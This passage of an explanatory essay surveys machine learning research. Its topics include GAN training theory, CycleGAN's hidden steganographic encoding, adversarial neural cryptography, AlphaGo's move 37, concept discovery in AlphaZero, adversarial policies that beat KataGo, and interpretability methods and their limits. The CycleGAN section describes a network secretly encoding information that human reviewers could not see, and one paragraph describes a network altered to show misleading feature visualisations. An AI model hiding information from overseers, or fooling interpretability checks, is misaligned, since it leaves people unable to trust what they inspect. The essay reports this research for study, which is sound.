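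Most practitioners keep a running average of the generator's weights and use the averaged network to make the final images, because it nearly always does better than the generator being trained. Mescheder's circles may explain why, since the average of many points on a loop lies near its centre. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) also uses the averaged generator during training, by penalising the current generator when its images differ from those of the averaged one.

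They proved that this turns the circles of the Dirac-GAN into inward spirals, for any strength of the penalty. The proof covers two weights and one running average, and assumes infinitely small steps and a starting point near the solution. Their evidence for larger networks is experimental. On 256×256 faces, the method lowered the FID of ProjectedGAN, a convolutional design, from 3.90 to 3.15, and matched the original score with about 32% of the training. On StyleNAT, which is based on transformers, the FID rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27. The proof does not predict that the two networks would respond differently.

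In *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity*, Filippone and Linhard (2026) show that a large enough generator, if trained perfectly and given enough random numbers, could approximate any smooth distribution of images. Their analysis assumes at least as many random numbers as there are values in the image, which is 12,288 for a 64×64 colour image, while many GANs use about 100. They also argue that the GAN objective itself does not prevent overfitting, and that adding noise or smoothing the training generally improves results.

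None of this work predicts which faces a convolutional GAN will learn to draw and which it will leave out, or describes what the generator's neurons do. Researchers have studied the neurons by experiment, with methods such as GAN Dissection. Theory has come closer to practice for small convolutional diffusion models. Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of the whole field, that each theoretical approach reveals a real mechanism but imposes its own assumptions, which is a fair description of GAN theory too.

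### Solutions nobody asked for

Even when training reaches a low loss, the networks may have got there in a way their designers did not intend. CycleGAN, introduced in 2017, learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps and another turns maps into photographs, each with its own discriminator. The first generator could produce realistic output by turning every photograph into the same plausible map, so the objective also requires cycle consistency, meaning that turning a photograph into a map and back should recover the original photograph.

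A street map shows a building as a plain grey shape and leaves out whatever is on the roof, so it should be impossible to recover the original photograph perfectly from the map. Yet Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the recovered photographs contained rooftop details. In one, a pattern of dark dots on a white roof reappeared in the right place, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

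The first generator had encoded the information in the map as faint, fine-grained variations in colour that people could not see. Increasing the contrast made the pattern visible. When the researchers added noise too weak to change how the map looked, the recovered photograph lost much of its detail. They could also alter a map imperceptibly so that the second generator turned it into an aerial photograph of a different place.

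The objective allowed this. The discriminator checked that maps looked real, the cycle requirement checked that the photographs could be recovered, and a hidden code satisfied both. Chu's group pointed out the similarity to adversarial examples, though here one network had learned to make the invisible changes because another network could decode them. An engineer who looked only at the maps and the recovered photographs would have concluded that the system understood maps very well.

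An earlier paper, *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (Abadi and Andersen, 2016), trained three networks, called Alice, Bob and Eve, without specifying an encryption method. Alice received a 16-bit message and a 16-bit key and produced a coded version, which Bob had to decode with the key and Eve without it. Alice and Bob were trained to make Bob accurate and reduce Eve to guessing. The goal was not to make Eve wrong about every bit, because reversing Eve's answers would then reveal the message. In successful runs, Bob recovered almost every bit and Eve did only slightly better than chance, even when replaced with new networks trained from scratch. Arora and colleagues cited this as an example of GANs designing "good cryptographic primitives", but that overstated the result, since some training runs failed and no one proved that the codes were secure.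 Eve was also a network of modest size that saw only coded messages, whereas real codebreakers can use mathematics and may get to choose messages for Alice to encode. Coutinho and colleagues (2018) later found that networks trained against a weak Eve are more likely to end up with an insecure code. When they trained against a stronger attacker, the networks learned the one-time pad, an unbreakable cipher known for about a century.

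## From 2016: moves in Go and chess that no expert expected

Unlike the networks that rediscovered the one-time pad, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which trained partly against earlier versions of itself, found something experts did not know. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one. Lee, one of the strongest players in the game's history, had predicted a "landslide" in his own favour, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In the second game AlphaGo played a move so odd that the commentators could not tell whether it was good.

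Go has simple rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19×19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling the last empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A Go position typically has about 250 legal moves and a chess position about 35, so looking three moves ahead means checking nearly 16 million positions in Go and about 43,000 in chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo avoided most of this work with two kinds of convolutional network that treat the board as an image. A policy network picks out the moves worth examining, and a value network estimates who is winning.

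The policy network had 13 layers and learned to predict human players' moves using 30 million positions from an internet Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. The group then trained a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself and reinforcing the moves it made in games it won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

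When the group first trained the value network on human games, the network memorised the games. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network could match a position to its game and output that game's winner. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The group then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the stronger policy network had played against itself. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, and the small gap between them showed that the network was now generalising.

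A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the networks. It follows one line of moves from the current position, evaluates the position at the end, and updates its record for every move along the way. Then it starts again from the top. At each branch it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the lines that went through this move, N is how often the search has tried it, and P is the probability the policy network gives it. Each evaluation is the average of the value network's estimate and the result of quickly playing the game out with a much simpler program. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move the search has tried most often.

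P therefore determines which moves the search tries first, but not which one it ends up trying most. Suppose a common move has a P of 50% and a rare one a P of 0.01%. The common move's bonus, u, starts out 5,000 times as large, but it shrinks each time the search tries that move, and after 4,999 tries the two bonuses are equal. If the common move has led to poor positions, the rare move will at some point have the highest total, and the search will try it. From then on the result depends almost entirely on Q. If the rare move keeps leading to good positions, the search keeps returning to it until it is the most tried move.

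AlphaGo played better when the move probabilities P came from the network that imitated people than when they came from the stronger copy trained by self-play. Silver's group presumed this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had learned to focus on the single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger copy's games. AlphaGo therefore used predictions of human moves to guide its search, but evaluations learned from self-play could lead it to choose a different move.

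### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line. Players normally made shoulder hits closer to the edge, because a stone on the fifth line lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory beneath it. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the American commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, praised the beauty of AlphaGo's opening after the game. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, later told Google Arts & Culture that move 37 went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced player would have chosen it.

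Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network estimated this figure, which measures how unusual a move is; no one had counted such moves in human games. People can find moves that are just as unusual. Google gave the same odds for Lee's brilliant move 78 in the fourth game. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake, and Lee won.

The policy network had learned from human games, so it assigned move 37 a very low probability in the search. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's high evaluation must have come from self-play. Training also involves a good deal of chance, and Bailey points out that another run on the same human games might never have explored moves like this one. That version of AlphaGo would not have learned their value.

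It is less clear whether the move won the game. Lee lost at move 211, but *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) cites an expert commentary in which he was judged to be ahead for several stretches after move 37. AlphaGo's own evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage in the closing phase, but no stronger player existed at the time to check it. KataGo, a free Go program available by 2019 and far stronger than any human, would have made one exchange of stones elsewhere and then played the same move, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). This is good evidence that the move was sound, although KataGo also learned by self-play and could share some of AlphaGo's errors.

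### What professionals could explain afterwards

People began to make sense of move 37 almost at once. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), a blog post dated the day of the game, connected it with two earlier black stones that had also looked strange. Move 15 was a small threat that professionals usually save for much later, and move 29 added to it. Move 37, a shoulder hit, made the three stones work together, and AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory where it had seemed to be giving territory away. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes how move 37 also affected another part of the board, forcing Lee to defend and later to retreat by two rows.

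Six months later DeepMind published long commentaries on all five games, with AlphaGo's evaluations during play. Fan Hui wrote them with two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (American Go E-Journal, 2016). By then a professional could say what move 37 had achieved, but it was much harder to explain why it was better than the ordinary moves available, or how to recognise other positions that needed a similar move.

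Players imitated AlphaGo anyway. It often invaded the corner early, at the point three lines in from both edges. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reported that professionals were trying this in tournaments, although no one fully understood why some of the new moves worked and the moves had not yet led to consistent wins. Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that players now felt freer and that no move was impossible any more.

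Professional Go players eventually improved by departing from traditional strategies, according to a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls his delight at the study. More recently, Shin Jinseo, the top human player, played KataGo and received a two-stone handicap, roughly equal to one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two, as Lantz describes in *Go Lives*. The handicap means that KataGo was still the stronger player, but a modest head start was enough for him to beat it.

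### Looking for unknown ideas inside AlphaZero

People who study a program's games by eye tend to notice patterns that already have names. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked for ideas in the network itself. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. AlphaZero has one network for both policy and value, and its search is similar to AlphaGo's.

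Schut's group assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal values. At the layer they mainly used, the network represents each chess position as 16,384 numbers. A concept vector gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. Earlier researchers had found familiar concepts this way by giving a program labelled examples, such as positions with and without a material advantage. Because no one can label examples of an unknown concept, Schut's group took its examples from AlphaZero's search.

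The search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. If the chosen line is better because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along it. For each position the group therefore looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ holds the internal values on the chosen line and z⁻ those at the same depth on a rejected one. When the line is good because it prevents something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the total sets most weights to zero, which keeps irrelevant information out. The problem is also convex, so a standard program can find the best answer without getting stuck on a worse one.

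A layer with three neurons can illustrate the idea. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so this example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than each rejected line. If the chosen line's internal values differ from those of one rejected line by (2, 0, −1), the vectors (0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both meet the requirement. If they differ from those of a second rejected line by (2, −3, 1), the first vector still gives 1, but the second gives −1 and fails. That leaves (0.5, 0, 0), so the concept depends on the first neuron alone. Schut's group likewise compared each chosen line with many rejected ones to rule out vectors that fit by accident.

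They first tested the method on concepts that people already know. At the main layer, vectors for the presence of particular pieces held for 99% of new examples, those for a standard set of strategic themes held for 92%, and those for concepts used by the chess engine Stockfish held for 76%. When the group pushed the network's internal values slightly along a strategic vector, the network chose better moves on puzzles about that theme, which shows that it used these vectors when choosing moves.

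### Two filters

To find difficult ideas, the group searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The search produced many vectors, most of them useless. A vector might apply to only one position, or describe something every chess player knows.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, the group took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students learned useful concepts much faster from the concept's own examples, and 50 passes through a small set of examples could replace tens of thousands of rounds of self-play. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

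The second filter tested for novelty. The group ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. The two sets of positions were about equally varied, but at the main layer AlphaZero's spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human ones 7,857. The group then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of AlphaZero's directions, and again from the same number of human ones. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the more accurate copy for every number they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

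### Four grandmasters

Four of the world's best players, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, tested the surviving concepts. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

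| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 0, then 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 4, then 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 3, then 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6, then 7 of 16 |

Schut and colleagues report the percentages, and the last column is calculated from these and the number of puzzles. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The fourth grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

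One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further to attack a knight, waited for a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's defence. Several moves later, White could therefore give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before instruction and two of four afterwards.

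The lesson failed for another concept, taking space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one, because the opponent could keep an extra pawn. AlphaZero's move allowed this in return for leaving the opponent's rook badly placed.

### How new, and how well learned

The study is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn from these examples, but it had no comparison group. The grandmasters might have improved as much after seeing random positions from AlphaZero's games, just by getting used to its style. Schut's group ran this check on the student networks but not on the grandmasters. The later puzzles may also have been easier. But the scoring was strict. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

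The case for novelty is weaker. The filter compared AlphaZero's games with human games, but it did so inside AlphaZero's network, and a grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in play. Schut and colleagues concede that players have long used bishop moves to provoke weaknesses. The plan that the weakness serves may be new, along with the disregard for rules of thumb about material and king safety. One participant described AlphaZero's ideas as "something new", and another comment described a plan as "not natural". The participants who reacted this way understood the parts of an idea but would not have combined them.

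The grandmasters had to work out the concepts from examples, because nobody knew how to put them into words. The researchers could show only that the first concept was statistically related to two familiar ones, space and recapture. A person can therefore learn something from a network before anyone has explained it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the comparison of chosen and rejected lines to try to separate and catalogue the concepts involved. *AI Finds A Way* adds that models can now give reasons for their actions in English, which would greatly help players if the reasons match the calculation behind the move.

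Schut's group studied only standard chess, as *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out. That paper studied a different network, a transformer that plays at a rating of 2750 without any search, roughly the level of the stronger grandmasters in Schut's study. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, the transformer's strength fell to a level nearer an amateur's. Much of its skill evidently depended on positions that resembled its training games.

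### A superhuman program that amateurs could advise

KataGo has a weakness that appears in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass.

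The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. Wang's group added a rule to prevent such passes and trained another adversary, which exploited a more serious flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not defend the group until it was too late, although amateurs can see the danger.

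This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo followed and evaluated 10 million lines of play per move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that most amateurs can beat it, while KataGo beats every professional. The adversary therefore doesn't beat KataGo by being the stronger player. The method also worked against other superhuman programs without retraining. Human experts learned it by studying the games and used it to beat several of these programs without a computer's help.

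Adversarial examples in images exploit networks in a similar way, but the attacker here had far less freedom because it could not make imperceptible changes to the board. KataGo could also search ahead before each reply. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. One might expect a program that trains by trying to beat itself to find its own weak points.

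### Three attempts at a defence

To fix this weakness, KataGo's developer began training it in December 2022 on the kind of position it gets wrong, by starting a small share of its self-play games from hand-made ring positions. The new networks never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained the adversary further against the defended version. The adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variation on the old trick. This further training took 8% of the computing power that the defence had used.

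Adding more training positions did not solve the problem. A network from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to a retrained adversary, even with 65,536 search visits per move. A different adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings. It exploited the rule against repeating an earlier board position and made KataGo give up two stones for nothing. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, but did less well against deeper search.

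Tseng's group next trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, losing only a few games in a hundred when it used enough search. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A new adversary from outside the nine rounds won 81% at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

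The nine rounds made attacks less reliable and increased the computation they needed. The new adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help it. But KataGo still hadn't learned what amateurs know. Nearly all the successful attacks used rings that differed in size, position or the stones inside them. KataGo had to learn each variation almost from scratch, though these differences hardly matter to a person.

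The third experiment tested a suspected cause of the vulnerability: the local filters of convolutional networks, which all the vulnerable programs were thought to use. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Such a rule might fail, for example, when a chain of stones forms a loop.

Tseng's group therefore trained a vision transformer, whose layers are not limited to local patches, from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals. An adversary with some extra training beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games when the transformer made 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings even on a small 11×11 board.

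### Why the flaw exists

A program can thus have the flaw without a convolutional network, so convolution alone cannot explain it. The network's design may still affect how bad the flaw is. Tseng and colleagues cite tests of a hybrid network, part convolutional and part transformer, which handled ring positions better than a similar convolutional one but was still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) also tests such a hybrid against the ring adversary, to measure how well it handles information from distant parts of the board. Tseng's group does not rule out that a deeper transformer would do better still.

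They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which both sides have the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, building one carries no penalty, and the network can settle on a way of judging groups that works in all the games it trains on. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training, though long, explored only a tiny part of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

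This explanation would account better for how the flaw arose than for why it survives. The defended versions of KataGo were trained on many rings but still failed on slightly different ones. The developer's idea of a local rule fits that failure better, if transformers can learn a similar rule. The two explanations are compatible, and Tseng's group did not test either by training a Go program with a different method.

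Their suggestions include training against a whole population of opponents with different strategies, as some programs for other games do, and finding attacks with less computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. With enough varied attacks in training, a network might have to learn the general idea of a ring. A person needs far less training, since players who understand the trick can easily teach a novice how to defend against it.

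## From 2017: attempts to read the inside of trained networks

If KataGo has a rule for judging whether a ring of stones is safe, that rule is somewhere in its weights. Researchers have had more success finding such rules in networks that classify photographs, where they can look at what activates each part. Most of this work dates from 2017 or later, but it builds on Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 attempt to see what the inner layers of networks like AlexNet were doing.

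Zeiler and Fergus ran part of the network in reverse. They kept one value in a feature map, set the rest of the layer to zero and passed that value back down to the pixels. In the 4×4 picture of a bright bar, pooling kept a 6. The reverse pass puts the 6 back where it came from and multiplies it by the filter's weights, which gives three rows of −6, 0, 6, a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. For a deeper neuron the value passes back through several layers, and the result is a ghostly picture of whatever excited it. (In a convolutional network, "neuron" or "unit" usually means one filter together with its feature map.)

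The second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things such as dog faces, and the fifth to whole objects. The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer was missing some kinds of detail, so Zeiler and Fergus gave it smaller filters that moved in smaller steps, and the error rate fell.

### Pictures that excite one neuron

Feature visualisation, which Chris Olah and colleagues at Google developed into its best-known form in 2017, starts from random noise rather than a photograph. It uses backpropagation to find how each pixel affects a chosen neuron, changes every pixel slightly to increase the neuron's activation, and repeats both steps hundreds of times.

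For the edge filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, the left column of pixels gets darker and the right column brighter until they reach the limits of the scale. The middle column has a weight of zero, so it keeps its random starting values. The finished picture therefore shows an edge with noise in the middle, and a viewer can't tell that the noise has no effect on the neuron.

In a deep network, the plain procedure produces fine static that strongly excites the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable, much as an adversarial example does. Olah's group got recognisable pictures, which looked like fur, eyes or wheels, by shifting, rotating and resizing the image slightly before each step and by suppressing fine detail. But the pictures then reflect the researchers' choices as well as the network.

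Judy Borowski and colleagues (2020) measured how much such pictures help. People saw pictures that excited a neuron strongly or weakly and then had to say which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time when these pictures were feature visualisations and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Matching neurons to words

Feature visualisation leaves the naming to whoever looks at the picture. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, automates it. The group assembled more than 60,000 images in which people had marked the pixels that belonged to over 1,000 concepts, such as "dog", "wheel", "striped" and "red". For each neuron, the method then takes four steps:

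1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's feature maps.
2. Find the level that only the top 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that level.
4. For each concept, divide the area where the marked pixels and the concept overlap by the total area that either covers. If the best score is above 0.04, call the neuron a detector for that concept.

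The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the neuron's marked pixels and the dogs each cover 1,000 pixels in all. If they overlap by 77 pixels, the ratio is 77/1,923, or 0.04, so the neuron counts as a dog detector even though more than 90% of its marked pixels lie outside the dogs.

The group also asked people to judge the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 neurons (76%) in the last convolutional layer, compared with 57 of 96 (59%) in the first. They accepted the program's label for 71% of those 194, or a little over half of all the neurons in the last layer.

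Szegedy's group had reported in 2013 that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. If so, individual neurons would have no special importance, and researchers would have to look for meaningful mixtures instead, as Schut's group later did with AlphaZero. Bau's group tested this by replacing each neuron in a layer with a random mixture of all of them. The layer carried the same information and supported the same accuracy, but the method found far fewer distinct concepts. This is fairly strong evidence that training lines up some concepts with individual neurons.

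DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks and measured how much accuracy fell. Neurons that were easy to interpret, such as those that responded only to cats, mattered no more than ones that were hard to interpret. Networks that did well on unseen images also withstood deletions better than networks that had memorised their training images and could classify only those.

### Building a curve from lines

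To explain a neuron fully, a researcher also has to show how the layers below produce its response. The most complete example concerns ten neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. Each responds to curves at a particular angle. *Curve Detectors* uses these neurons as a test case because curves are only slightly more complex than the edges that everyone agrees a first layer detects, and because a program can easily draw them. So the researchers could vary a curve's angle and radius while leaving out fur, wheels and everything else that might activate the neurons. They concluded that the ten neurons had no meaningful second function and that together they detected curves at every angle.

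A simplified circuit shows how weights can build a curve from lines. Suppose the layer below detects rising, level and falling lines, and the curve neuron looks at three positions side by side:

| Weight on | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Level line | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Falling line | −1 | −1 | +1 |

An arch has a rising line on the left, a level one in the middle and a falling one on the right, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A straight level line scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. An upside-down arch falls on the left and rises on the right, so it also scores −1. Rotating the whole pattern of weights makes the neuron detect the same curve at a different angle.

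InceptionV1 uses the same method with more positions, more angles and several layers. At each point along the curve, lines that run in the curve's direction excite the neuron, and lines that cut across the curve inhibit it. The ten neurons have nearly the same weights, rotated to different angles, although nobody designed them that way.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this account by building the circuit themselves. One of them wrote a short program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from edges up to curves, without copying the original weights. When the group showed artificial curves to both networks, the handmade neurons responded much like InceptionV1's over a range of angles and radii.

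This is close to what Lillicrap and Kording asked for, an understanding good enough to write the network without training it. However, the handmade circuit dealt poorly with colour and texture, which InceptionV1's curve neurons handle, so the explanation left out part of what those neurons do. The explanation also covers only one small family of neurons and took much expert labour.

*Zoom In*, an introduction to the same research programme, describes larger circuits that detect circles by combining curves, cars by combining wheels and windows, and dogs' heads by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue. The network has separate paths for left-facing and right-facing animals. When the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A prediction this specific is much less likely to be right by luck than a caption for a picture.

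### Switching off a generator's neurons

The same questions are easier to test in a GAN, because a neuron's effect is visible in the output. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested them in GAN Dissection (2018), using generators trained to produce scenes such as churches and bedrooms. They had a separate network label every pixel of the generated images and used the overlap test to find neurons that were active where, say, trees would appear. Then they changed those neurons and measured the difference in the output.

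When the group set the tree neurons to zero, the generator drew many of the same churches with fewer trees and filled the gaps with plausible buildings or sky. *What One Neuron Knows* describes this as evidence that a network can represent a recognisable object in very few neurons, even when its training data have no labels. In generated conference rooms, switching off the corresponding neurons largely removed people and curtains but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser.

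The group also switched on the door neurons at chosen points in an image. On the wall of a building, this produced a door in a matching size and style, but in the sky it usually did nothing. Whether a door appears therefore also depends on later layers, which combine the neurons' activity with the surroundings and can override it.

The most practical result was a way to reduce visual faults. Someone looked through the images that most strongly activated each of 512 neurons and identified 20 neurons associated with smears and other defects. Switching these off lowered the FID on bedroom images from 43.2 to 27.1, while switching off 20 random neurons left it unchanged. A person could therefore repair a trained generator without knowing why training had produced the faulty neurons.

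A later method, GANSpace (Härkönen and colleagues, 2020), finds the directions in which a generator's internal values vary most, rather than examining single neurons. A user then moves along each direction to see what changes in the image. Some directions controlled the camera angle, the lighting or a person's apparent age.

### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Doctors and engineers usually want to know about one particular image, and the most common tool for this is the saliency map. The simplest kind uses backpropagation to calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for "Samoyed", and shows the pixels with the largest effect as the brightest. These maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants that look cleaner. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during backpropagation, which gives crisp outlines. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the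 last convolutional layer to produce a soft patch of colour over the relevant region.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) checked whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A network with random upper layers can't classify images, so an explanation of its decision should change completely. The maps from simple slopes and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed and still outlined the object. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

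In the same year, Nie and colleagues explained this by showing mathematically that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network's output. The same analysis applies to the reverse pass that Zeiler and Fergus had used, so their pictures looked like parts of dogs partly because the method copied those parts from the photograph.

Defenders of saliency maps replied that the check has faults. Binder and colleagues (2023) pointed out that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so the same edges and textures still stand out and a map might reasonably still highlight them. They also found that the methods that did best on the randomisation check were not always the best at picking out the pixels that changed the output. This is a good reason not to rank methods by the check alone, but it doesn't justify trusting a map that looks the same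 when most of the network is random.

### What a map cannot settle

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credit it gives to all the inputs adds up to the difference between the network's output and its output on some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, when one network is the sum of two others, the map for that network is the sum of the maps for the other two.

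A network with a single input shows the problem. Take a pixel with brightness 1, a baseline of 0, and two possible networks:

output = x

output = 3x − 2x²

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual pixel value, so any complete method must give the pixel a credit of exactly 1 both times. But brightening the pixel to 1.1 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88, even though the credit is the same. The theorem extends this to many inputs. If the network could be any member of a rich enough family, these methods do no better than guessing on questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the score.

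The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that all maps of real networks are useless. Bilodeau's group also suggested stating the question precisely and then running the network on altered inputs. DeGrave's group did roughly this when they got the idea from saliency maps that the side markers on X-rays mattered, then swapped the markers to gather evidence.

Feature visualisation has a similar weakness. Geirhos and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its feature visualisations showed unrelated pictures while its behaviour on photographs stayed almost the same. They added a small circuit that distinguished synthetic pictures from photographs, which was not hard because the two look nothing alike.

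Ordinary networks contain no such trap, but the group also found that, through much of an ordinary network, feature visualisations activated the layers differently from photographs of the same thing. A picture made by optimisation may therefore reveal little about how the network processes the images it is used on.

The better defence is that people have used such pictures to make predictions that came true. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a method that arranges visualisations of many neurons' joint activity into a map. When researchers looked at how a classifier distinguished woks from frying pans, they noticed noodles near the woks. They then added noodles to the corner of frying-pan pictures and fooled the network 45% of the time. Researchers had still better evidence for curve detectors, where they again started with visualisations but also used artificial stimuli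 and a handmade copy of the detectors.

### Cats, cars and mixed neurons

Even a perfect picture of what a neuron responds to most strongly may not show everything it responds to. *Zoom In* described an InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a circuit diagram with one label per neuron will be badly wrong.

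The leading explanation was superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines this as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons, nearly at right angles to the others. This works if few features are present at once. The essay also notes that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, so a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition.

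Anthropic (2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron when it argued that neurons are not a natural unit for people to study. Many researchers switched to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's values from a much longer list of features while using only a few of them at a time. Ideally, cats and cars then get separate features instead of sharing a neuron.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network whose curve neurons researchers already knew best. The autoencoder found more curve detectors, at angles the known ones didn't cover, so the family was less complete than it had looked when people studied individual neurons. It also split some mixed neurons into simpler features.

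### Circuits found by program

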